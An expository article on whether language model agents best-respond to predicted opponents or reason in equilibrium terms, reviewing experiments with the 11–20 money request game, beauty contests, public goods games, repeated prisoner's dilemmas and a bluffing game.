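# Do language model agents best-respond to predicted opponents or reason in equilibrium terms?

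## What best response and equilibrium play each predict

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Businesses and researchers now use language models as agents that make choices on somebody's behalf. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) lists financial trading, contract negotiation and policy simulation among the uses. In all of these, the result also depends on what other parties do, and game theory is the study of such choices.

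Game theory offers two accounts of how a capable player might choose. The player can predict what the opponent will do and pick the strategy with the highest payoff against that prediction, or it can find an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player would want to change theirs alone, and play its own part. A language model may instead produce the published answer to a familiar game without working anything out, because its training text very likely includes decades of writing about the best-known games, as Zhang and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*.

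### The basic terms

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. Rock-paper-scissors has two players with three actions each, and we can write its payoffs as 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

The players move at the same time, so each can react only to a belief, meaning the probabilities that a player assigns to the opponent's actions. Suppose Ann believes that Bob will play rock with probability 60 percent, and paper and scissors with 20 percent each. Paper then earns her 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 on average, rock earns 0 and scissors −0.4. Paper is her best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given her belief. It is still her best response if the belief is wrong, or if Bob plays scissors and she loses.

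A player with a dominant strategy doesn't need a belief about what the opponents will do, because that strategy is at least as good as any other whatever they do. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and defecting gives each a higher payoff whatever the other chooses.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both players defect. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in single actions, because at least one player would always do better by switching. Its equilibrium uses mixed strategies, in which players choose actions at random with set probabilities. Each player picks each action a third of the time, and neither can raise their average payoff by changing strategy alone.

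Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli define equilibrium as a state in which every player best-responds to a belief and every belief is correct. An equilibrium player is therefore also a best-responder, one who believes that the opponent will play the equilibrium. The two accounts differ only in what the player believes about the opponent, and they predict the same choice if the opponent does play the equilibrium.

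*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives conditions on players' knowledge that are sufficient for this to happen. In the simplest case, each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will choose. Their choices then form a Nash equilibrium by definition, since each is optimal given the others. With two players, if both know the game, know that the other is rational, and know each other's beliefs, then those beliefs form an equilibrium. On this view, a mixed strategy does not require players to randomize. Each player takes one definite action, and the probabilities describe the opponent's uncertainty about it. The conditions are not necessary, so an agent's choices can also match an equilibrium by accident.

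People in laboratory experiments often don't play the equilibrium, and economists have mostly explained this by loosening one of its two requirements. Level-k reasoning keeps the exact best response but drops the requirement that beliefs be correct. A level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. If level 0 plays rock out of habit, level 1 plays paper, level 2 plays scissors, and level 3 plays rock again, so nobody can tell level 3 from level 0 by their moves alone. Zhang and Sarkar build their experiments around this problem, because an action reveals how deeply a player reasoned only in a game where every level leads to a different action.

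Quantal response loosens the other requirement by making best response noisy, so that better actions are more likely but not certain. In a common version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff), where λ measures precision. With λ = 2, Ann from the example above would play paper 61 percent of the time, rock 27 percent and scissors 12 percent. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built an equilibrium from this idea, in which players respond noisily and expect the same noise from others. As the noise vanishes, their solution approaches Nash equilibrium.

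### The 11–20 money request game

Arad and Rubinstein designed the game in *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (2012) to make step-by-step reasoning about as easy as possible. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

A player who ignores the other player asks for 20, the largest sure amount. A player who expects 20 asks for 19 and collects 39. A player who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on down to 11. Nobody can undercut 11, so the best response to 11 is 20. The best responses therefore form a cycle, and the game has no equilibrium in which each player always makes the same request.

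The beliefs behind each step can be uncertain. If Ann thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Bob asks for 19 and a 40 percent chance that he asks for 20, then asking for 18 earns her 18 + 12 = 30 on average, while asking for 19 earns 19 + 8 = 27, so she should still ask for 18.

The equilibrium must be mixed, and one can derive it from the fact that a player will randomise only among requests that pay the same on average. Asking for 20 always pays 20, since no one can ask for 21. Every other request in the mix must therefore also pay 20 on average. P(20) denotes the probability that the opponent asks for 20.

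- Asking for 19 pays 19 + 20 × P(20). For this to equal 20, P(20) must be 5 percent.
- Asking for 18 pays 18 + 20 × P(19), so P(19) must be 10 percent.
- The same step for 17, 16 and 15 gives 15 percent for 18, 20 percent for 17 and 25 percent for 16.

These add up to 75 percent. For 14 to be worth asking for, 15 would need a probability of 30 percent, but only 25 percent is left. All of that goes to 15, so asking for 14 earns just 19 on average, and nobody in equilibrium asks for less than 15.

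Against an opponent who is sure to ask for 20, the best response is to ask for 19, which earns 39. The equilibrium mix asks for 16.75 on average and gets the bonus only in the 10 percent of cases where it lands on 19. The bonus therefore adds 2 on average, for a total of 18.75, which is less than the 20 a player would get by always asking for 20. Against another equilibrium player, every request from 15 to 20 earns an average of exactly 20, so predicting the opponent gives no advantage.

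Real opponents fall somewhere in between. Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics undergraduates in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows what each request would have earned on average against those students.

| Request | Equilibrium (%) | Students (%) | Average earnings against the students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 6 | 20.0 |
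| 19 | 10 | 12 | 20.2 |
| 18 | 15 | 30 | 20.4 |
| 17 | 20 | 32 | 23.0 |
| 16 | 25 | 6 | 22.4 |
| 15 | 25 | 1 | 16.2 |
| 14 | 0 | 6 | 14.2 |
| 13 | 0 | 3 | 14.2 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 12.6 |
| 11 | 0 | 4 | 11.0 |

Nearly three-quarters of the students chose 17, 18 or 19, one to three steps from the top. In equilibrium, half would have asked for 15 or 16, but only 7 percent did. The best reply to this group was 17, so the students who picked it had predicted their classmates' choices well. The equilibrium mix would have earned an average of about 20.3 against these students. It falls much less short of the best reply here than it does against someone who always asks for 20.

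Arad and Rubinstein infer that the students stopped at three steps because they did not expect others to go beyond two. If so, a shallow choice reflects a player's beliefs about others, not the player's ability. Alaoui and Penta's *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (2017) tests this explanation. Some players were taught the strategic structure of a very similar game, but not how others play, and then faced people who had not had the lesson. If a player's earlier choice had rested purely on beliefs about the opponents, the lesson should not have changed it. A large fraction of players did change their choice when they faced opponents they thought more sophisticated, so their own understanding had limited their earlier choice. Both belief and ability can limit how many steps a player takes, and a single request does not show which one did.

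A match with the equilibrium can mislead in the same way. Lindner and Sutter (2013), in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11–20 money request game*, found that people under time pressure came closer to the equilibrium frequencies, "perhaps coincidentally". Hurried players are unlikely to have worked out a mixed strategy over six requests. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli report that language models tend to settle on one request or a few instead of mixing in the equilibrium proportions.

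### The beauty contest

The other standard test comes from a remark by the economist John Maynard Keynes about newspaper competitions in which readers tried to pick the face other readers would find prettiest. Nagel (1995) studied a numerical version in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average, usually two-thirds, wins the prize.

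With that fraction, the only equilibrium is for everyone to say 0. If anyone named a positive number, two-thirds of the average would be below the highest number named, and the player who named it could improve their chances by going lower. Elimination leads to the same answer. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 67 and no guess above 67 makes sense. If everyone sees this, no guess above 44 makes sense either, and repeating the reasoning lowers the limit toward 0.

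A level-k player starts instead from 50, the average of random guesses. Each step of reasoning takes two-thirds of the previous guess, giving about 33, 22, 15 and then 10. The guesses approach 0 but don't reach it in any finite number of steps. Unlike the 11–20 chain, this one leads to the equilibrium, so a very deep reasoner and an equilibrium player make practically the same guess.

In Nagel's sessions, the first-round average was 36.73. Nobody chose 0, and almost half of the guesses were near 33 or 22. The target was two-thirds of the average, about 24.5, so a guess of 0, the game's unique solution, would have been further off than any guess between 1 and 48. The same people played four rounds and saw the results each time, and their guesses fell towards 0. In every round the most common choice was about two steps below the previous average, so guesses fell because the average kept dropping,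 not because players reasoned more deeply. A group can approach an equilibrium this way even if no member thinks in equilibrium terms.

*One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compared three contests run by newspapers and a magazine, with about 7,900 entrants in total. These readers had a week or more to think, and the equilibrium was now among the most popular answers, along with 33 and 22. It still lost all three contests, in which the averages were 18.91, 25.47 and 22.08 and the winning numbers were 13, 16.99 and 14.7.

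The number of players matters. With only two, the target is always closer to the lower guess, so the lower guess wins. Guessing 0 therefore wins or ties against any other guess, which makes it a dominant strategy, as Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) explain in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*. With three or more players, 0 is no longer dominant, and the right guess depends on what one expects the others to guess. An agent that guesses 0 in the two-player game may only have noticed that 0 is dominant. In a larger group, the same guess requires the agent either to believe that its opponents are highly rational or to choose without any belief about them.

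### Three ways to tell the readings apart

A guess of 0 or a request for 17 reveals little by itself because it fits many explanations. Experimenters learn more by changing one feature of the game and checking whether the answer changes. If they change only the opponent, a best-responder should change its answer, while an equilibrium player and a model that recalls a stock answer should answer as before. The best-responder and the equilibrium player should both change their answers if only the payoffs change, but not if only the story does, and the recalling model should do the opposite.

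People change their play when their opponents change. Barak and Costa-Gomes had 72 students play a three-person beauty contest against other students and then against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The average guess fell from 29 to 23. Much of the drop came from students who switched to 0, the equilibrium guess, often because they expected the models to reason well. For those students, 0 was a best response to opponents they expected to play the equilibrium. Both models had actually guessed 50, but 0 still beats two guesses of 50 because the target is then about 22. Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, also found that people go more steps down the 11–20 chain against opponents they believe to be more sophisticated. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli ran this test on eight language models by describing the opponents as humans, language models, experts or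 copies of the model itself, and the implied depth of reasoning shifted with the description.

The test does not always distinguish best response from equilibrium play. If the game has a dominant strategy, no player should change its choice when the opponent's label changes. A best-responder that considers every opponent perfectly rational will not change its choice either. A label can also change a model's choice without affecting its beliefs about the opponent. For example, the word "expert" may lead a model to recall the textbook solution even if it has formed no view of what experts do.

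Changing the payoffs is the better way to detect whether a model is recalling an answer. Zhang and Sarkar changed the 11–20 game so that players request 50 to 70, with a bonus of 24 for undercutting the opponent by two and only 8 for undercutting by one. Against an opponent who requests 70, the best response is 68, which earns 92. A model that applies the memorized rule "one less" requests 69 and earns 77.

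Some payoff changes also distinguish an equilibrium player from a best-responder. If the bonus in the original game is doubled to 40, the same derivation as before gives an equilibrium mix that extends down to 12, and the average request falls from 16.75 to 15. The best response to someone who asks for 20 is still 19. An equilibrium player should therefore ask for less on average, while a best-responder with a fixed belief should not change its request. But beliefs may change too. Alaoui and Penta found that people play more steps of reasoning when the stakes rise, so lower requests after an increase in the bonus could come from deeper level-k reasoning as easily as from a recalculated equilibrium.

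Arad and Rubinstein's own variants avoid much of this problem. In one, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. This leaves the equilibrium mix unchanged, because nobody asks for 11 in equilibrium. But the share of students who chose 19 rose from 12 to 47 percent, presumably because 20 had become more attractive and they expected more people to request it. In another variant, every request below 20 costs the same three shekels. The equilibrium flattens to 15 percent on each number from 15 to 20 and 10 percent on 14, but the students chose much as they had in the variant with the extra bonus, with 40 percent on 19. The students' choices did not follow the changes in the equilibrium, which is strong evidence against equilibrium reasoning in people.

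The newspaper contests offer a rough human comparison for how changing the story affects guesses. The *Financial Times* used the game to introduce a series on finance. The Spanish daily *Expansión* mentioned Keynes and the stock market, and a German science magazine told a fairy tale about a country where beauty depends on hair length. The guesses peaked in much the same places each time. The averages differed, but the editors had changed more than the story. For instance, the *Financial Times* printed a worked example in which 20 was the winning number, which may have lowered guesses.

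With language models, an experimenter can go further and remove the story altogether. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli used a bare table of payoffs with single letters for actions, which leaves little for a model to recognise. If a model plays well in a famous game and badly in an unfamiliar one of the same difficulty, the most likely explanation is recall. A change of answer between two stories is weaker evidence of recall when the stories suggest different opponents. Stock traders sound more sophisticated than schoolchildren, so a best-responder would be right to guess lower against them. A careful experimenter therefore specifies the opponent in both versions.

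## The case that language models play equilibrium strategies

Most models that researchers have tested do not play the equilibrium exactly. The case for the equilibrium reading rests on the fact that larger models and reasoning models (which write out extended reasoning before they answer) often play closer to equilibrium than other models. If this trend continues, equilibrium should predict how the most capable agents play, even if it predicts current ones badly.

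A plausible explanation for the trend is that more capable models can follow a chain of best responses further, and in the beauty contest that chain leads to the equilibrium. They may also predict that their opponents are capable, and the best reply to a very deep reasoner in that game is close to 0.

### Guessing games

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five models sixteen versions of the beauty contest that earlier researchers had run with people. Each model answered each version 50 times, without feedback, and had to explain the number it chose. One version copied Nagel's game, with 18 players, a target of two-thirds of the average, and undergraduates as opponents.

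A level-k player who starts from 50 will guess 50 × (2/3)^k, so a guess corresponds to k = ln(guess/50) / ln(2/3) steps. The last column below gives k for each average guess.

| Player | Average guess | Implied steps from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students | 36.73 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.24 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.01 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.22 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.86 | 3.0 |
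| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.80 | 7.1 |

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) summarises the result as a guess of around 18 for models against 37 for people. A guess of 18 implies about 2.5 steps, but the five models in the table average 15.6, or about 2.9 steps. The figure of 18 better fits a Llama model with 405 billion parameters that Alekseenko and colleagues tested separately. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count roughly measures its size.) The clearest evidence for the trend includes the Llama models, which guessed 53, 39, 43, 34 and 18 on average at 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

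A guess of 18 is still above the equilibrium guess of 0, though, and most of the models' explanations don't describe equilibrium reasoning. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort all 4,000 explanations by type. In about 3 percent, the model stated that everyone should choose 0 in equilibrium, and in another 17 percent it reached 0 by following the steps to infinity. In roughly 80 percent, it stopped after one or a few steps. Llama 4 Maverick supplied more than half of the explanations that led to 0. It seems to have gone straight to the equilibrium most of the time, and its average guess of 2.80 probably doesn't reflect seven steps of reasoning. Forty-four guesses of 0 and six of 22 would give nearly the same average and spread.

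The guesses also changed with the opponents. In a 24-player version, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 0.38 on average against people with high scores on a test of cognitive reflection, and 24.92 against people with low scores. The other four models shifted in the same direction. An equilibrium player would guess 0 in both cases. But the prompt also told each model that it had the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, so a model may have guessed higher because it was playing the part of a weaker reasoner, rather than because it was best-responding to weaker opponents.

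A lower guess can be worse play. Against Nagel's students, a guess of about 24 would have hit the target. The two GPT-4o models came closest to that number, and Llama 4 Maverick, the model nearest to equilibrium, was furthest away.

Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, used a less famous guessing game, so models can rely less on recall. Two players each have their own permitted range and multiplier, and each earns more the closer their guess is to their multiplier times the other's guess. Suppose Ann may guess from 100 to 900 with a multiplier of 0.5, and Bob from 100 to 500 with a multiplier of 1.5. If Ann expects Bob to guess at random, his average is 300 and she should guess 150. If she expects Bob to reason one step, he would multiply her average of 500 by 1.5 to get 750, but his limit is 500, so she should guess 250. With a third step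 of reasoning, she should guess 112.5. In equilibrium, Ann guesses 100 and Bob guesses 150.

Kader and Lee had each language model play a sequence of sixteen such games 100 times, then estimated the average number of reasoning steps using the cognitive hierarchy model. This model is related to level-k, and in it each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the types that reason fewer steps.

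| Player | Estimated steps |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview (reasoning) | 2.84 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking (reasoning) | 1.94 |
| People | 1.78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 1.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 |

Only o1-preview came near three steps, and its margin of error, 1.78 to 4.08, overlaps with the margin for people. The gap between the three reasoning models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still supports the trend. So do the results for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, the other two models without extended reasoning. Kader and Lee left both out of this game because they could not reliably give the best response even when told the opponent's guess.

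Their results in other games don't fit well with a general move toward equilibrium. In the beauty contest with a multiplier of two-thirds, o1-preview averaged 4.42 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking 4.00. With a multiplier of 4/3, three steps are enough to reach the equilibrium, as the guess rises from 50 to 67, then 89, then the maximum of 100. Yet o1-preview's estimate fell to 0.95 steps and every other model's to zero. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had mostly learned from versions in which the numbers go down. In the 11–20 money request game, people averaged just over three steps and outperformed every model except, on one of two measures, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

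### The missed dominant strategy

The two-player beauty contest should be the easiest case for an equilibrium player, because 0 is a dominant strategy against any opponent. Alekseenko and colleagues collected 500 answers to this version, and the models never identified 0 as dominant in their explanations. Average guesses ranged from 19 to 26 against first-year students and from 1 to 20 against the audience of an academic conference on decision-making. Llama 4 Maverick nearly always chose 0 against the conference audience but averaged 18.66 against the students.

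Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, found the same gap. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and reworded the rules to make the game harder to recognise. No model ever guessed 0, even when the prompt described the model as a professor with expert knowledge of game theory. In the original human experiment, about 10 percent of students and 36 percent of professionals guessed 0. The procedure may have contributed, since it asked each model to predict the opponent's guess before choosing its own. This order leads the model to best-respond to a prediction, even though the game doesn't require one.

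Extended reasoning may close the gap between models' play and equilibrium. In the two-player game, Kader and Lee estimated 7.09 steps of reasoning for o1-preview, which they describe as practically fully rational play. Their estimates for the other two reasoning models were about two steps.

### Free-riding and defection

In a public goods game, each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone. Teo used a standard version in which four players each receive 20 tokens, and every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. A contributed token therefore returns only 0.4 tokens to the player who gave it, but 1.6 to the group as a whole. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. Free-riding means contributing nothing while benefiting from the others' contributions.

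Reasoning models free-ride more than other models. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning in the Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude families, and tested o1 in a one-shot public goods game. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) also found that reasoning models become free-riders. Teo takes both results as a sign that capable models return to the inefficient equilibrium that game theory predicts.

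The result fits the equilibrium, but a much simpler calculation explains it equally well. In a one-shot game, keeping a token earns 1 and contributing it earns 0.4, whatever the others do. A model can compare these two numbers without predicting what its opponents will do or using the concept of equilibrium. More free-riding therefore shows that reasoning models track their own payoffs more closely, or put less weight on the group's. It can't distinguish equilibrium players from best-responders, because both would contribute nothing.

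Repeated games are more demanding because a player's choice now can affect what the others do later. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players should defect there. Their choices in the second-to-last round cannot change that outcome, so they should defect in the second-to-last round too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so in equilibrium both players defect throughout the game.

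*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind, in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games. The models knew the number of rounds and saw the full history of play. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices by some of the models in ten-round social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games.

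| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |

Last-round defection is therefore common but not universal. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 took the first step of backward induction but mostly went no further, so their play was still far from the full equilibrium. Affonso compares the Gemini pattern to a different equilibrium, in which a player cooperates to build a reputation and then exploits it by defecting at the end.

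Best response explains the pattern too. The larger models in this study played only against fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Against tit-for-tat, nine rounds of cooperation and a final defection earn 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, the most any plan can earn. Defecting in every round, as the equilibrium requires, earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14.

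GPT-5 Nano, one of the smaller models in the study, comes closest to the equilibrium. It cooperated 1.5 percent of the time across all the cooperation games, compared with 48.4 percent for the larger GPT-5.4 and 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation fell from one generation to the next among OpenAI's small models and rose among Google's. Capability alone does not make models more likely to defect, and Affonso attributes the differences mainly to how each developer trains its models.

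Affonso does find more agreement in competitive games. The models' scores for strategic depth varied far less than their cooperation, and turning on a thinking mode raised these scores in all three pairs of models that allowed the comparison. However, one of the five games used to calculate the score is named after the 11–20 game but has different rules, and Affonso gives its equilibrium as both players asking for 15. Under those rules either player would gain by asking for 14, so part of the score is higher for models that play closer to a point that is not an equilibrium.

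### Measuring the distance with quantal response

Researchers can also try to measure how far a language model's choices are from equilibrium by estimating λ, the precision of a player's choices in the quantal response model. λ is 0 for a player who chooses at random and grows as the choices approach exact best responses. To estimate it, researchers calculate the expected payoff of every available action and find the value of λ that makes the language model's recorded choices most likely.

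Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, used a bluffing game. Each player privately receives a value from 1 to 6, claims to have that value or a higher one, and decides which of the opponent's claims to challenge. A player who challenges a bluff gains 4 points, and one who challenges a true claim loses 2 points. In the equilibrium they calculated, one-third of the claims at each level open to challenge are bluffs. A challenge then earns 1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 2 = 0 points on average, so the opponent gains nothing by challenging more or less often. Players reach this bluffing rate by always bluffing with a 1 or a 2 and never with a higher value.

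The estimates of λ ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o mini. At 0.53, a model is about 1.7 times as likely to choose an action as one worth a point less, and at 1.11, about three times as likely. The estimates do not support the capability trend, because the highest belongs to an older and smaller model.

The λ estimates are also a poor measure of distance from equilibrium. If all payoffs were ten times as large and the model made the same choices, the estimate would be ten times smaller, so estimates from games with different payoff scales are not comparable. The calculation also assumed a formula for each model's belief about its opponent and used payoffs that differ from the actual game's. Even without these problems, a high λ would indicate only that the model best-responds precisely to the assumed belief, and equilibrium also requires that belief to be correct. Pechon-Elkins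 and Chun found that a fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as any equilibrium or quantal response model they tried, so they treat λ only as a summary of the data.

The first version of their study, from March 2026, reported that bluffing converged to an equilibrium rate of 34 percent. That rate was not an equilibrium of the game the models had played, and missing data had produced much of the apparent convergence. Two reasoning models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 mini, often reached their word limit before answering. The software then silently recorded a claim of 1, which can never be a bluff. In a comparison auction, it recorded missing answers as the equilibrium bid, so a model that hadn't answered looked perfectly rational. The corrected study has no usable λ for either model in the bluffing game and can't show whether extended reasoning brings play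 closer to equilibrium.

### Equilibrium as the limit

Defenders of the equilibrium reading can accept most of these objections and still argue that models will approach equilibrium play as they become more capable. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, concludes from the Llama results that larger models tend to "converge toward the theoretical mathematical optimum". On this view, o1-preview's success in the two-player beauty contest matters more than the failures of models without extended reasoning. Defenders can also cite a reasoning model's near-equilibrium bidding in auctions, and theorems that give conditions under which repeated play converges. The strongest models of December 2026 are more capable than any in these experiments and may well play closer to equilibrium.

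The trend is less regular than this reply requires. Teo tested six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5, and found that guesses in the beauty contest mostly fell as the models grew to 14 billion parameters, but the largest, with 32 billion, guessed 44.44 at every setting. That is 100 × 2/3 × 2/3, the highest guess that survives two rounds of elimination, so the model may have started from 100 and stopped after two steps. The 32-billion model also kept contributing in the last round of a public goods game, even when the prompt identified it as the last round. All these models are small by current standards, and Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in larger ones.

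Whether deeper reasoning leads to equilibrium also depends on the game. In the 11–20 game, best responses form a cycle, so a model that takes more steps of reasoning gets no closer to the equilibrium mix.

Even in the beauty contest, a capable model should guess 0 only if its opponents are capable too, or it believes they are. A model that knew exactly how Nagel's students would play would guess about 24, and a more capable model would have no reason to go lower. Two strong models that expect deep reasoning from each other would both guess close to 0, whether they were playing the equilibrium or best-responding. We can't tell from such matches which they are doing, so a more informative test is how a strong model plays against an opponent it knows to be weak.

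## The case that they best-respond to a predicted opponent

To best-respond, a model must predict what its opponent will do and calculate the best reply. It might do one well and the other badly. Experimenters test the calculation by telling the model exactly how its opponent decides what to play. They test the prediction by giving the model only a short description of the opponent or a record of the opponent's past moves.

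Recent models calculate well. Their predictions are harder to judge, but they change with the opponent, which an equilibrium player's choices would not do.

### Calculating the reply to a given belief

In 2025, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tested eight models on the beauty contest, the 11–20 game and a game presented only as a table of payoffs. Five were reasoning models (OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 32B), and three were not (DeepSeek V3, Mistral Small 3.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking). All eight are well behind the strongest models of December 2026.

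To test calculation alone, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli stated the opponent's level in the prompt and explained what the levels mean. They scored each answer by its best-response regret, which is the highest payoff available against that opponent minus the payoff of the model's choice. For example, a level-2 opponent in the 11–20 game asks for 18, so asking for 17 earns 37 and has a regret of 0, while asking for 20 earns 20 and has a regret of 17. In this game and in the payoff table, only a regret of 0 counted as a best response.

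The beauty contest used unusual numbers, with eleven players choosing between 1,250 and 8,761 and a target of nine-tenths of the average. Starting from the midpoint of about 5,005, the first four best responses are 4,505, 4,054, 3,649 and 3,284, and the chain reaches the equilibrium of 1,250 at step 14. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5 percent of the value for the right step. The range of winning guesses is wider. If the other ten players all choose 5,005, any guess from about 3,810 to 5,004 wins.

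Most of the models followed the imposed belief to deep levels, and the reasoning models did so more reliably. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli attribute many of the errors in the beauty contest to arithmetic, because accuracy often improved when they allowed a margin of 10 percent. But each step of reasoning lowers the answer by 10 percent, so an answer one step too deep also falls within the margin, and the improvement doesn't settle whether the errors were arithmetic.

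The payoff table was meant to rule out recall. The model chooses one of six rows (A to F), the opponent chooses one of six columns (K to P), and each combination has its own payoff. The chain of best responses starts from a level-0 player who chooses at random.

| Level of reasoning | Column the player expects | Best row | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any of the six, at random | C | about 64 on average |
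| 2 | K | B | 77 |
| 3 | N | D | 82 |
| 4 | O | E | 85 |
| 5 | P | F | 94 |
| 6 | M | A | 96 |

Deeper levels alternate between F and A. As printed, the game pays both players the same amount for every combination.

The game is a limited test because both players receive identical payoffs, so neither has to anticipate a rival. A model can arrive at A just by looking for the largest payoff, 96, and choices did lean towards the highest payoff when the prompt described the opponent as an expert. The game also has two pure-strategy equilibria, A with M and F with P. From level 5 onwards, every best response is also an equilibrium action, so a choice of A or F can't distinguish a deep best-responder from an equilibrium player. The game does test whether a model can follow a short chain of best responses through payoffs it has never seen.

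### Games in which every depth has its own action

In many familiar games, including rock-paper-scissors, different levels choose the same action. Zhang and Sarkar give the example of two people who each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. If the pool holds five books and three pens and a level-0 player claims four books and one pen, a level-1 player's best response is to claim the remaining one book and two pens. A level-2 player expects that claim and takes the rest, four books and one pen, which is the same as the level-0 claim.

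Zhang and Sarkar therefore require each level, up to the greatest depth tested, to choose a different action. Besides the modified 11–20 game with requests from 50 to 70, they built three games that meet this condition.

- In an all-pay auction, two players bid from 0 to 10 for a prize worth 12, and both pay their bids. Level 0 bids 0, and each level bids one more than the level below.
- In a version of the Nash demand game, two players each demand between 1 and 20 from a prize of 20. If the demands fit within the prize, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise the lower demand receives 80 percent of what it asked for and the higher one receives nothing. Level 0 demands 20, and each level demands one less until level 9 reaches 11.
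- In the ring game, five players sit in a circle and each picks a number from 1 to 20, which is also their basic payoff. A player gets a bonus of 10 for choosing exactly three less than the neighbour on the left, and a bonus of 3 for choosing exactly seven more than the neighbour on the right.

In the other games, a model could notice that each level subtracts two, or adds one, and extend the pattern without working out any best responses. The table shows why this shortcut fails in the ring game, assuming that both neighbours choose the same number.

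| Both neighbours choose | Payoff from three less | Payoff from seven more | Payoff from 20 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 + 10 = 27 | not allowed | 20 | 17 |
| 17 | 14 + 10 = 24 | not allowed | 20 | 14 |
| 14 | 11 + 10 = 21 | not allowed | 20 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 18 + 3 = 21 | 20 | 18 |
| 18 | 15 + 10 = 25 | not allowed | 20 | 15 |

A model that keeps subtracting three would answer 8 in the fourth row, where the best response is 18. The best responses then continue through 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13 before returning to 20.

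Zhang and Sarkar gave these games to Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told them to think step by step before answering. When the prompt described the opponent's level, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek chose exactly the right action in 71 to 93 percent of trials, depending on the model and the game. Qwen and DeepSeek reached 86 and 87 percent in the ring game, so they can't have relied on a simple pattern.

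Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the written reasoning without seeing the final answer and extracted what each player expected its opponent to do. The stated beliefs and the actions nearly always implied the same depth of reasoning. True agreement may be somewhat lower, because the comparison excludes trials in which the belief or the action didn't match a single level, and those trials are more likely to contain confused reasoning.

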